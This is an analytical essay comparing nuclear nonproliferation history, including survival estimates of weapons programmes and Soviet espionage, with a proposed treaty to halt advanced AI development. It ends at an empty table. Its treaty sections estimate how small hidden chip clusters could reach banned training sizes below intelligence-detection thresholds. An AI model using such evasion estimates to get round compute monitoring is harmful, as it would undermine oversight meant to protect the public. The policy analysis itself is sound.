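# How Long Technology Controls Delayed Nuclear Weapons and Other Technologies, and What That Implies for a Halt on Advanced AI

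## What would an AI halt deny, and which delays does history record?

A technology-denial regime is a set of secrecy rules, export controls, treaties and enforcement meant to keep a technology from actors who lack it. Since the 1940s, governments have built such regimes around nuclear weapons, uranium centrifuges, missiles, computers and the machines that make computer chips. Some targets got the technology within a few years, some took decades, and many states never tried. Some researchers now want governments to use much the same instruments to halt the development of the most advanced AI. This record matters to that debate because the value of a halt depends on how many years it would last before someone broke it.

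In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, published a full draft treaty for such a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Under the treaty, states would keep anyone from building it until researchers can do so safely, which may take decades. The United States and China would lead through an Executive Council that acts by consensus, and a technical body under the council would coordinate inspections and update the treaty's numbers. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not yet exist.

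### What the MIRI draft forbids

Most of the rules depend on counting arithmetic operations. Developers create an AI model by training it, a long computation that adjusts the model's parameters (billions or trillions of numbers) until its outputs improve. One arithmetic operation is a FLOP (floating-point operation). Total FLOP is the usual measure of a training run's size, and FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how states could verify AI agreements, defines a compute threshold as the amount of computing above which a violation becomes possible. Negotiators can write a threshold in either unit. The MIRI draft uses total FLOP for training runs and FLOP per second for collections of chips.

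MIRI's proposal would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who would check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of existing models would be limited to 10^23 FLOP per run, because the parameters of many are public and no state can recall them. The 10^24 threshold was below ordinary practice when MIRI set it. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more compute than that. Scher and colleagues expect a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to be harmless with current algorithms, but they wanted a margin in case the algorithms improve.

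Inspectors cannot watch a computation from a distance, so the draft treaty would control the hardware. It measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a chip that data centres use for AI. In a step called chip consolidation, each state would have 120 days from the treaty's start to locate every cluster of chips above a set size and register it at a site open to inspection. Large data centres would stay in place and in private hands, but they would be monitored. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. If inspectors could not establish what a group of chips was doing, its operator would have to switch it off.

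The limit for each set is 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster exceeds it by having more computing capacity than 16 H100s or more than their combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes. The memory test is meant to hinder people who might spread one large training run over many small clusters. The limit is still 16 in the version that Scher and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI, although according to the full draft the technical body may need to lower it, perhaps to 8. It applies to each cluster separately, and Article V does not cap the total number of chips outside monitored sites, provided that nobody pools or networks the small sets, rotates them among sites to defeat monitoring, or trains a prohibited model on them.

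The number 16 comes from calculating how long that many H100s would take to reach the monitored and banned bands. At the low numerical precision common in training and at half their peak speed, they perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. A hobbyist could therefore reach the monitored band, at 10^22 FLOP, in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach the banned one, at 10^24 FLOP. At the same speed per chip, a hidden cluster of 100 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about four months, and a cluster of 1,000 in about twelve days. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find a site with 10,000 chips, but they consider 1,000 unclear and expect that the search may become quite difficult below 100.

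New chips are easier to track than old ones. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates nearly all of the most advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines TSMC needs. Under the draft, monitors would track each new chip from the factory to a registered site.

Limits on computing alone would weaken over time, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues take this compute efficiency gain to be about threefold a year, based on historical evidence. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the draft treaty therefore also restricts research on training spread across distant sites, better AI chips and ways of making them, and methods that would make general-purpose systems much more capable or much cheaper to train. Medical diagnosis, industrial automation and other narrow uses would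 stay legal. Enforcement would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, which Scher and colleagues consider feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

Some states would stay out. In a separate post, MIRI's governance team proposes offering them supervised computing if they join and denying them chips and chipmaking equipment if they do not. Sanctions and trade restrictions come next. Against an actor credibly moving towards superintelligence, members could then use cyber operations and seize or destroy hardware, though the draft reserves force for emergencies and for cases where the alternatives have failed. A member that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice and help neutralise its large clusters before it goes.

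All of this targets the making of a model much more than its use. Barnett (2026) explains why in *The Closing Window*. A developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model but only a few to run it, and once a dangerous model exists, no state could prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. The halt would therefore deny everyone, including the two states in charge of it, a kind of model that nobody yet has.

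### Why people compare it with nuclear nonproliferation

MIRI itself models the treaty's first article on the corresponding article of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it cites the cameras and seals that international inspectors use at nuclear plants as precedent for cameras in data centres.

The core of a nuclear weapon is made of fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. In practice this is highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and getting enough of it is the main obstacle for a state that wants the bomb. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the fissile kind. Enrichment raises that share to a few per cent for most power reactors and to around 90 per cent for weapons. A centrifuge plant enriches uranium using large numbers of gas centrifuges. Governments guard the technology closely because the same type of plant can supply a power station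 or a weapons programme. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor, and a reprocessing plant separates it from the spent fuel.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, signed from 1968 and in force since 1970, addresses this obstacle with a bargain. States that had already tested weapons promised not to pass them on, and the rest promised not to acquire them, in return for help with civilian nuclear power. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects the materials and sites that members declare. After India, which had not signed, exploded a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on common limits for sensitive sales. In the 1990s, after the discovery of a secret weapons programme in Iraq, the IAEA wrote stricter inspection rules, which bind only the states that accept them.

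Carl Robichaud, writing in *Asterisk*, draws a parallel between nuclear and AI controls that appeals to people who worry about AI. Regulators of a dangerous technology need a choke point. For nuclear weapons it is fissile material, which a small number of conspicuous plants produce. For AI it is most likely computing power, which sits in server clusters that observers can also find. He adds that the parallel breaks down quickly, since experts agree on what a safe reactor looks like but not on what safe AI looks like.

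A forecaster with no direct evidence about a new case can make a first estimate from the outcomes of similar past cases, known as a reference class. The estimate depends heavily on which cases are included. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, a small share of the world's countries. Robichaud's explanation is that the vast majority of states weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against the bomb, and that states willing to accept the drawbacks would, with time and luck, get it. Controls therefore look much more successful when the reference class includes every country than when it includes only those that tried to get the bomb, because most countries' restraint came from not wanting it.

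Scher and colleagues claim only that past agreements show governments can set up such mechanisms, not that the mechanisms will work on AI. They also note that nuclear nonproliferation contains a weapon that already exists, whereas their treaty would prevent one from existing. As a precedent for prevention, they cite the 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons, but they acknowledge that its text does not try to stop anyone from testing such a weapon or making one by accident.

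### Four ways to count the years

Claims that a control "bought ten years" can refer to different intervals. The Soviet Union's first nuclear test, on 29 August 1949, is a good case for distinguishing them because two of the intervals happen to be the same length.

| Measure | What it counts | Soviet bomb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision-to-capability time | Years from a state's decision to pursue a technology until it has a working version | About 4, from Stalin's order of August 1945 |
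| Follower lag | Years between the first actor's success and a later actor's | About 4, from the American test of July 1945 |
| Counterfactual delay | Extra years a control caused, compared with what would have happened without it | Unknown |
| Holding time | Years from the start of a halt until someone builds the prohibited kind of system | None, since no halt existed |

The top two rows agree because Stalin happened to order a full-scale programme within weeks of the first American explosion, so both measures start at about the same time. Soviet physicists had run a small research effort since 1943, and counting from then raises the decision-to-capability time to six years while the follower lag stays at four. The two measures differ far more for North Korea, which first tested a weapon in 2006, a follower lag of 61 years, but had no weapons programme to delay for a good part of that time.

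Neither interval measures the delay caused by secrecy. Measuring that delay would require knowing when the Soviet Union would have tested a bomb if the Americans had kept no secrets, which nobody can observe. The delay was surely shorter than four years, because Soviet engineers had to build reactors and plants however much they knew. Contemporary forecasts do not settle the question either. A 1949 American intelligence report, which Robichaud cites, put the earliest possible date of a Soviet weapon at 1950 and the most likely date at mid-1953. The Soviet test came months after the report, so the most likely date was about four years too late. That error shows how far analysts overrated the obstacles facing the Soviet Union, not how long secrecy delayed the bomb.

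An AI halt should be judged by its holding time, meaning the time until the first project breaks through, and the early nuclear record contains no example of this. No agreement existed to prevent the first bomb, and the United States kept building bombs after 1945. The nearest example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, if it is treated as a ban on any new nuclear-armed state anywhere. It entered into force in 1970 and India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974, so by this measure it held for four years. The measure is harsh, because India never joined and had begun its work earlier, and most members have kept their promise for half a century. But Scher and colleagues set themselves the same standard, since they hold that a breakout to superintelligence cannot be allowed to happen even once. If five secret projects would succeed after 9, 14, 20, 25 and 40 years, the halt holds for 9 years, even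 though the average is almost 22.

A violation would not by itself end the holding time. Inspectors learned in the 1990s that both Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium, but only North Korea went on to build a bomb. Similarly, a hidden training run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would violate the MIRI treaty, but with 2025 algorithms it would produce a model smaller than many already in use.

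People debating AI sometimes use follower lags as if they were holding times. Scher and colleagues guess that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. That follower lag covers only the time to reach the current frontier, and they say the distance from there to superintelligence is unclear. A halt that also bound the followers would have to be timed differently. For a secret project started after the halt begins, the holding time is the wait until some government or group decides to defy the ban plus the years it then needs to succeed. The wait depends on politics, but several decades of nuclear programmes provide cases of how long the work takes.

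## How long did states take to build a nuclear weapon after deciding to?

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans timed 17 nuclear weapons programmes from the year a state's leaders decided to build the bomb to the year the state either had one or gave up. He began with a widely used dataset by Sonali Singh and Christopher Way, which separates states that only explored nuclear weapons from those that actively pursued them. He kept only the pursuers, so the list leaves out states that hedged without launching a dedicated project.

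A successful project's time runs until the first successful nuclear test or, in rare cases, until the state puts working weapons into service without a test. A failed project's time runs until the state drops the goal. Hymans also changed a few of Singh and Way's entries. He removed Argentina because his own research had found no weapons project there. He added Yugoslavia, whose President Tito ordered a project in 1974, and Syria, whose suspected reactor Israel bombed in 2007. North Korea's project was unfinished when Singh and Way published, and he set its end at 2009.

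### The 17 programmes

The end years below come from adding each duration to its start year.

| Start | State | Outcome | Years | End |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1942 | United States | Success | 3 | 1945 |
| 1945 | Soviet Union | Success | 4 | 1949 |
| 1946 | United Kingdom | Success | 6 | 1952 |
| 1954 | France | Success | 6 | 1960 |
| 1955 | China | Success | 9 | 1964 |
| 1958 | Israel | Success | 15 | 1973 |
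| 1964 | India | Success | 10 | 1974 |
| 1970 | Libya | Gave up | 33 | 2003 |
| 1970 | South Korea | Gave up | 8 | 1978 |
| 1972 | Pakistan | Success | 18 | 1990 |
| 1974 | South Africa | Success | 5 | 1979 |
| 1974 | Yugoslavia | Gave up | 13 | 1987 |
| 1978 | Brazil | Gave up | 12 | 1990 |
| 1980 | North Korea | Success | 29 | 2009 |
| 1982 | Iraq | Gave up | 9 | 1991 |
| 1985 | Iran | Undecided | 26 | 2011 |
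| 2001 | Syria | Gave up | 6 | 2007 |

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment sites in June 2025. As of October 2026, Iran is still not one of the nine countries with nuclear weapons, so its entry would now be 41 years without success.

All seven programmes that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average according to Hymans, though the durations in his figure average 7.6. Of the ten that began in 1970 or later, only Pakistan's, South Africa's and North Korea's succeeded, and those took about 17 years on average. Hymans calls this a puzzle, because most analysts expected building a bomb to get easier. In 1976 the economist Thomas Schelling predicted that within ten or fifteen years even comparatively non-industrial countries would not find it difficult. Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, veterans of the American nuclear establishment, wrote in 2009 that any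 well-industrialised society with enough money and determination could build a bomb in less than three years. No state in the table has done so, and the fastest, the United States, took three years. Hymans attributes the slowdown to leaders who mismanage their scientists, but there are several competing explanations.

### Why the average of the successes is too short

The ten programmes that built a weapon took 10.5 years on average. That average leaves out the seven that did not, including Libya's, which ran for 33 years, and Iran's, which ran for 26. Those seven account for 107 of the 212 years that the 17 programmes ran in total.

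Averaging only the successes also biases the result towards fast programmes, especially among recent ones. Syria started in 2001, and Hymans's data stop about ten years later. A Syrian success after five years would have counted in the average, but one after 20 years would have come too late to be included.

Averaging all 17 durations, which gives 12.5 years, does not fix this, because it treats Libya as if it had got the bomb in its 33rd year and Syria as if it had got one in its sixth. Syria had no bomb after six years of work. Statisticians call such a case censored, meaning that it ended, or was last observed, before the event they are timing. The six abandoned programmes and Iran are all censored cases.

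### A survival estimate, step by step

Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients leave a trial before it ends, and they usually solve it with the Kaplan–Meier estimate. For each year with a success, they divide the number of successes by the number of cases still running. A censored case counts as running until it drops out.

All 17 programmes were still running when the United States succeeded in year 3, which left 16/17, or 94 per cent, without a bomb. In year 4 the Soviet Union succeeded, one of 16 still running, so the share without a bomb fell to 94 per cent times 15/16, or 88 per cent. South Africa succeeded in year 5, and Britain and France in year 6.

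Censoring starts to matter after that. Syria stopped at six years and South Korea at eight, so ten programmes rather than twelve were still running in year 9, when China succeeded. China's success reduces the share without a bomb by a tenth, from 71 to 64 per cent. The ten include Iraq, which stopped in year 9 but by convention still counts as running in that year.

| Years since decision | Programmes still running | Successes | Estimated share still without a bomb |
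| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 17 | United States | 94% |
| 4 | 16 | Soviet Union | 88% |
| 5 | 15 | South Africa | 82% |
| 6 | 14 | United Kingdom, France | 71% |
| 9 | 10 | China | 64% |
| 10 | 8 | India | 56% |
| 15 | 5 | Israel | 44% |
| 18 | 4 | Pakistan | 33% |
| 29 | 2 | North Korea | 17% |

The share still without the capability first drops below half in year 15, so the median time from decision to capability is about 15 years, compared with a mean of 10.5 years for only the states that succeeded. Extending Iran's entry to 41 years doesn't change the median but raises the last figure from 17 to 22 per cent.

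A cruder calculation gives nearly the same answer. Ten successes in 212 programme-years is a success rate of a little under 5 per cent a year. If every programme had that chance each year, half would succeed within about 15 years. The agreement is partly luck, since the chance plainly differed between early and late programmes.

### When does the clock start and stop?

Israel is the median case, and its dates are the most disputed in the table. It has never openly tested a weapon and does not admit to having any, so historians must infer when it got them. Hymans (2010) writes in *When Does a State Become a "Nuclear Weapon State"?* that Israel has had operational weapons "probably since 1973, and perhaps as early as 1967". The 15-year duration in his book matches the later date, and the earlier one would shorten it to nine years.

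Other researchers disagree with him about both the start and end dates of Israel's programme. Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"*, date the start to 1955 and count Israel as a nuclear state from 1966, 11 years later, when it was ready to assemble all the components. They also cite the historian Avner Cohen, who dates the first device to 1967 and deployment to 1969. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, date the work from 1949 to 1967, or 18 years. R Documentation's *nuclearWeaponStates*, the notes to a dataset for the statistics language R, dates it from the end of the 1948 Arab–Israeli war to the Vela incident of 1979, or 30 years. The Vela incident was a flash over the southern ocean that some analysts attribute to an Israeli test.

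Israel is an extreme case, but the three academic codings agree exactly on only one of the ten successes, the United States.

| State | Hymans | Jo and Gartzke | Monteiro and Debs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 6 | 11 | 7 |
| France | 6 | 6 | 14 |
| China | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Israel | 15 | 11 | 18 |
| India | 10 | 16 | 20 |
| South Africa | 5 | 8 | 10 |
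| Pakistan | 18 | 15 | 18 |
| North Korea | 29 | No weapon by 2006 | 41 |

Many of these differences arise because the sources choose different start dates. Monteiro and Debs count from the year a state began to explore nuclear weapons. They count 14 years for France because they start in 1946, while the other two start in 1954, when Prime Minister Pierre Mendès-France authorised a weapons programme. For Britain, Jo and Gartzke start with the wartime project that Churchill approved in 1941, and Hymans starts with the national effort after the war. South Africa's start could be dated to 1971, when the minister of mines let scientists investigate nuclear explosives, or to 1974, when the prime minister ordered them to develop the capability.

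The recorded start of a secret programme may be the year somebody noticed it. Jo and Gartzke use the year the leader authorised the programme where they can find it. For undeclared programmes, they use the year suspicious nuclear activity visibly increased. They date North Korea's programme from 1982 because South Korean intelligence first reported construction at Yongbyon then, though they think a concerted effort may have begun as early as 1980. Such dates are probably too late, which makes the durations measured from them too short.

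The work usually started before the decision to build a weapon, even when that decision is well documented. According to Hymans, most states that began programmes after 1970 had already run a research reactor for years, and India already had separated plutonium when it launched its project. The durations in the table start at the decision, so two states with the same duration may have begun with very different equipment and skill.

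Analysts also disagree about when to count a programme as finished. Some count a state as nuclear-armed once it has a significant quantity of fissile material, roughly enough for one bomb. Hymans objects that outsiders often cannot tell when that has happened, and that turning the material into a weapon is harder than it looks. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1993 that North Korea probably already had one or two weapons, made from plutonium it had produced before 1992. By that reckoning its programme took about 12 years. But according to reports Hymans cites, documents North Korea handed over in 2008 indicated that it had removed no plutonium from the reactor before 1992. Its 2006 test yielded less than a kiloton, and Hymans counts it as a failure, so he uses 2009 as the end date.

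Dating a state's first weapon by its first test also causes problems. Israel and South Africa had weapons without announcing a test, and Hymans dates the end of Pakistan's programme to 1990, although Pakistan first tested in 1998. *Explaining the Path and Pace of Nuclear Weapons Programs* (Koch, 2014) lists Pakistan's milestones. Pakistan decided to build a weapon in 1972, sped the programme up in 1975 and again in 1977, produced weapons-grade uranium in 1983 and could deliver a weapon by aircraft in 1986. Its leaders slowed the work in 1989, partly because they thought they had enough to deter an attack. After its 1972 decision, Pakistan took 11 years to produce weapons-grade uranium, 14 to be able to deliver a weapon and 26 to test one.

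The ten years counted for India end with its 1974 explosion, which the government described as peaceful. Hymans himself notes that the work was not strictly a weapons project. Jo and Gartzke count India as armed only from 1988, when it had components ready for quick assembly. They restart the count in 1972 because Indira Gandhi had cancelled the original project in 1966.

Because so few programmes are still running in the middle years, a new date for one country can move the median for all 17.

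| Cases and dates | Median years to a bomb |
| --- | --- |
| Hymans's 17 programmes, with his dates | 15 |
| The same, but Israel succeeds in 1967 | 10 |
| The same, but Pakistan succeeds in 1983 | 11 |
| The same, but North Korea succeeds in 1992 | 12 |
| The same, but India succeeds in 1988 | 18 |
| Jo and Gartzke's cases | 15 |
| Monteiro and Debs's cases | Over 20 |

Jo and Gartzke's data include 24 separate attempts by 21 states, and nine of those attempts had succeeded by 2006. They leave out Libya and Syria and include Germany, Japan, Sweden, Taiwan, Argentina and Romania, so the match with their median of 15 years is a coincidence. Monteiro and Debs cover 31 cases, ten of them successes. On their data, 50.6 per cent of programmes would still have no bomb after 20 years, and the next success is North Korea's, in year 41. Their median is longer because they include many states that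 looked into the bomb but never committed to building it.

Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017) distinguishes more explicitly between exploring a weapons programme and launching one. Of 31 countries that at least explored a programme, 17 launched one and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. (Another published summary of the paper gives 16 launches.) That is a success rate of about 59 per cent for states that launched a programme and 32 per cent for all that explored one. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024), which uses Bleek's categories, counts a state as possessing nuclear weapons only if it has a device it can deliver, whether or not it has tested one. Under that rule, India would count as succeeding well after its first test in 1974.

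*Nuclear Proliferation* (Blanc, 2008), a survey of 52 countries at the Institute for Defense Analyses, rated each country's technical potential on a four-step scale from nil to serial production. Leaving out the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, it also found that most countries on the top two steps took a decade or two to get there.

That matches a median of 15 years but is weak support for it, because Blanc deliberately tracked capabilities and ignored intentions. Argentina set up its atomic energy commission in 1950 and reached the second-highest step in 1990, when its enrichment plant opened. It dropped a step in the mid-1990s and regained it in 2000. If Hymans is right, Argentina was not trying to build a bomb at any point in this period.

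### Before and after 1970

A single median for all 17 programmes hides the difference between early and later programmes that struck Hymans. The seven programmes from before 1970, all of which succeeded, have a median of six years. The ten later ones have a median of 29 years, but that figure depends almost entirely on North Korea. South Africa succeeded in year 5. By the time Pakistan succeeded in year 18, five programmes had stopped and only four, including Pakistan's, were still running. The estimated share without a bomb was then still 68 per cent. It fell below half only when North Korea succeeded, with Libya the one other programme left in the calculation. If North Korea had given up in 2008, the later group would have no median.

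Success rates are steadier than medians here because they count every year of work. The early programmes produced seven successes in 53 programme-years, or one every 7.6 programme-years. The later ones produced three in 159, or one every 53, which is about a seventh of the early rate.

If a programme's start date had nothing to do with its prospects, the probability that all seven of the earliest programmes would be among the ten successes would be about 1 in 160. That is strong evidence that the earlier and later programmes differed in some way, although Hymans chose the dividing line after seeing the data. The exact year hardly matters, since no programme in his table began between 1964 and 1970. But many things changed at about the same time. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force, and the five nuclear powers it recognises had all built weapons by then. The states that tried later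 were generally poorer and less powerful, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the treaty from the effect of which states were trying.

### Giving up is not a neutral event

The survival estimate assumes that a state which stopped in year 8 would, had it continued, have had the same chance of building a weapon as the states that did continue. This is hard to believe for nuclear programmes, because a government that drops one usually does so for reasons connected with how the programme was going or what other governments were doing about it.

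Some programmes stop because they are failing. Hymans thinks Singh and Way rated Yugoslavia's second attempt as mere exploration because it achieved nothing. If the weakest programmes are the most likely to stop, the ones still running are better than average, and the estimate of 15 years is too short for a typical programme.

Other programmes stopped because outsiders intervened, and these may have been among the more promising. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 after receiving American guarantees of protection, and Taiwan dismantled its reprocessing facilities in 1976 under foreign pressure. *The Right Tool* (Petrovics, 2021) examined weapons-seeking states from 1945 to 2012 and found that offers of lasting peacetime commitments made a state more likely to give up its programme, with little risk of backfiring. Coercion sometimes worked but often risked encouraging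 the programme. If such offers went to capable states, their departure makes the estimated time to build a weapon too long.

Mattiacci and Jones, who study why states reverse course, avoid the assumption by modelling reversal as a separate outcome, alongside pursuit and acquisition. The same three outcomes can be counted directly in Hymans's table. Fifteen years after their decisions, eight of the 17 states had a bomb, five had given up and four were still working on it. The ninth state succeeded in year 18, bringing the total to more than half.

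Those counts also put limits on the median. If none of the programmes that stopped would ever have succeeded, half of the 17 would have a bomb by year 18. If each would have succeeded in the year it stopped, half would have one by year 9. On Hymans's dates, the true median must therefore lie between 9 and 18 years. For the ten programmes from 1970 onwards, the lower limit is 12 years and there is no upper limit, since only three succeeded.

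### What 17 cases can bear

Seventeen programmes are enough to give a rough range for the median, but little more. A 95 per cent confidence interval, the usual measure of how far chance alone could have moved an estimate, runs from 6 to 29 years by one standard method and from 9 years with no upper limit by another. Both methods treat the programmes as independent draws from a larger population, which they were not. Pakistan's leaders, for example, committed to the bomb weeks after India defeated them in the 1971 war.

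The curve is least reliable at its late end. Only three programmes lasted longer than 18 years, too few to distinguish a state that will succeed in its fortieth year from one that never will. A programme's duration also does not measure effort. Koch's history of Pakistan describes a programme that sped up and slowed down as its leaders' wishes changed, and Libya's 33 years cannot be read as 33 years of steady work.

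The early part of the record is firmer because no programme in Hymans's table was abandoned before its sixth year, so nothing up to that point has to be estimated. Five of the 17 programmes produced a bomb within six years, and four of those five had started before 1970. Of the ten later programmes, only South Africa's succeeded in less than 18 years.

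## How much time did secrecy buy before the first followers had the bomb?

The Soviet Union and Britain were the second and third states to build a nuclear weapon. No treaty banned their programmes. The United States held them back mainly by withholding information such as weapon designs, measurements and its methods for making fissile material. It also tried to keep uranium ore from the Soviet Union. These cases are therefore better evidence about secrecy than the later ones, in which export controls, inspections and diplomatic pressure overlapped.

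### The Soviet project

Soviet physicists were already working on nuclear chain reactions in 1939. The historian David Holloway thinks they could have built a bomb without stolen information, though more slowly (Atomic Heritage Foundation, *David Holloway's Interview*, 2018). Stolen information also did not start a programme by itself. In the autumn of 1941 a Soviet agent passed on a secret British report concluding that a bomb was feasible, but the Soviet government did nothing with it for about a year. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap.

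Stalin ordered a small research project in September 1942, and Holloway estimates that it had at most about a thousand people in early 1945. That May, Beria and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, asked for another 400. Two weeks after the United States destroyed Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it. About half of them were prospecting for uranium or mining it, mostly in East Germany.

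Kurchatov had first promised a bomb for 1947, so the test of August 1949 came two years behind his schedule. His worst problem was a shortage of uranium. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project (the American wartime bomb programme), had quietly bought up 97 per cent of the world's known supply, according to the historian Gordin in *How Long Until Armageddon?*. American troops also removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from the part of Germany that the Soviet Union was due to occupy. A Soviet team found another 100 tons there, which Kurchatov estimated saved a year on his first experimental reactor. The American hold on uranium did not last, because governments found that the metal was fairly common once they started looking for it.

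### What Americans expected

American forecasts of when the Soviet Union would get the bomb ranged from two years to never. Most of the forecasts below come from Gordin. The autumn 1946 forecast, the first by American intelligence, comes from *CIA Missed Stalins Bomb*, a history the CIA has released. Irving Langmuir's comes from Time's *World War III Preview*.

| Forecaster | When | Forecast | Year implied |
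| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Groves | September 1945 | 7 to 10 years at normal peacetime effort | 1952–55 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 6 years | 1951 |
| Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years if done in complete secrecy | 1960–65 |
| Irving Langmuir, chemist | 1946 | Perhaps 3 years | 1949 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 5 years | 1951 |
| US intelligence | October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 | 1950–53 |
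| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | At least 4 years, possibly over 20 | 1952 or later |
| CIA | July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 | 1953 |

Gordin points out that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer forecasts. Groves knew how hard it had been to build the factories and who owned the uranium. He was right that building factories and getting uranium would slow the Soviet Union most, but he missed that Stalin could direct a ruined economy toward the bomb regardless of the harm to civilians. The physicists' forecasts were closer mostly because they gave less weight to industry. None of the forecasts explicitly accounted for Soviet spies.

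Groves did not think that secrecy was the main obstacle. According to War on the Rocks, he told a magazine in June 1948 that the Soviet Union would need at least a decade even if it had received the full blueprints on the day Japan surrendered. In 1945 Rafferty, an American industrialist, estimated that the Soviets would need at least ten years to build an enrichment plant of the type used in the Manhattan Project without American knowledge. They first produced highly enriched uranium about six years later, in 1951, using stolen data on that process. They built their first bomb from plutonium instead.

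The CIA's forecast rested on little evidence. Its analysts admitted in *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum to President Truman, that they had to extrapolate from American, British and Canadian experience. Burr (2009) shows in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* that the analysts did not use relevant material that other parts of the agency had collected from the Soviet zone of Germany. On 20 September 1949 they again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union had tested one 22 days earlier, and American aircraft had already collected debris from the test.

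### How many years did the spies save?

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Kurchatov's designers copied the bomb because they were under pressure to work quickly. Other agents supplied thousands of pages on reactors, enrichment and plutonium.

In November 1950 Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb program by one to two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Five months later, congressional staff estimated in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951) that four men, including Fuchs, had advanced it by at least 18 months. Historians' estimates are roughly similar. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord,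 2022) gives one to two years as a common estimate and cites Richard Rhodes for two. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Holloway's view is that the stolen secrets saved "months or even years".

These estimates rest on different reasoning. The congressional staff argued by analogy. They wrote that the American programme would have been 18 months further on if the United States had known early in the war what the Soviet Union had learned by the end of 1945. But the American programme had plenty of uranium, so better information would have helped it more than it helped the Soviet one. The staff also counted Bruno Pontecorvo, who defected in 1950, a year after the Soviet test, though they had no proof that he had passed on anything before he defected.

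Rhodes's two-year figure comes mainly from Soviet scientists learning from spies, in March 1943, that a reactor could make plutonium for a bomb. Without spies they would have learned it in August 1945, when the United States published an official history of the project. For most of that time, though, the Soviet project was a small laboratory in a country at war, and it could not have used the whole head start.

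The largest disagreement is about what set the pace of the Soviet program. Suppose that finding uranium, building reactors and making plutonium takes four years whatever the designers know, while designing the bomb takes three years without stolen plans and one year with them. The stolen plans then save no time, because the bomb is ready after four years either way. Spying would save time only where it helped with the reactors and plants. Kurchatov said that spying let his scientists skip many laborious stages, but he also said that 100 tons of German uranium had saved a year.

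Historians are still identifying Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) covered the discovery of Oscar Seborer, an engineer at Los Alamos who passed on information about the bomb's design between 1944 and 1946. Estimates of how much spying helped the Soviets that were made before his discovery don't account for him.

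A rough calculation puts a limit on how long secrecy could have delayed the Soviet bomb. No programme in Hymans's table took less than three years. If the Soviet Union would have needed at least three years from August 1945 even with every American file, it could not have tested before August 1948. It tested in August 1949, so American secrecy, leaks included, delayed it by a year at most. Spies are usually credited with saving the Soviet Union one to two years, so perfect secrecy would have delayed the test by two to three years at most. This limit may be somewhat too low, since Soviet scientists had already done two years of research by August 1945, but it is more likely too high, because their country was in ruins and short of uranium.

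### Britain and the hydrogen bomb

British scientists were ahead of the Americans in 1941, and some later worked at Los Alamos. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended the cooperation and left Britain to build its own weapon. Britain took six years by Hymans's dates, two years longer than the Soviet Union, despite its scientists' experience. If three years is again the shortest possible time, the act delayed Britain by at most three years. The delay was probably shorter, because the Soviet programme shows how much time a state could save by giving the bomb priority over everything else.

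The hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear weapon, gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms and can be hundreds of times as powerful as the bombs of 1945. Ord lists the years in which the first five nuclear powers had each type, from which we can calculate the others' lags behind the United States.

| State | First fission bomb | Lag | First hydrogen bomb | Lag | Years from fission to hydrogen bomb |
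| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
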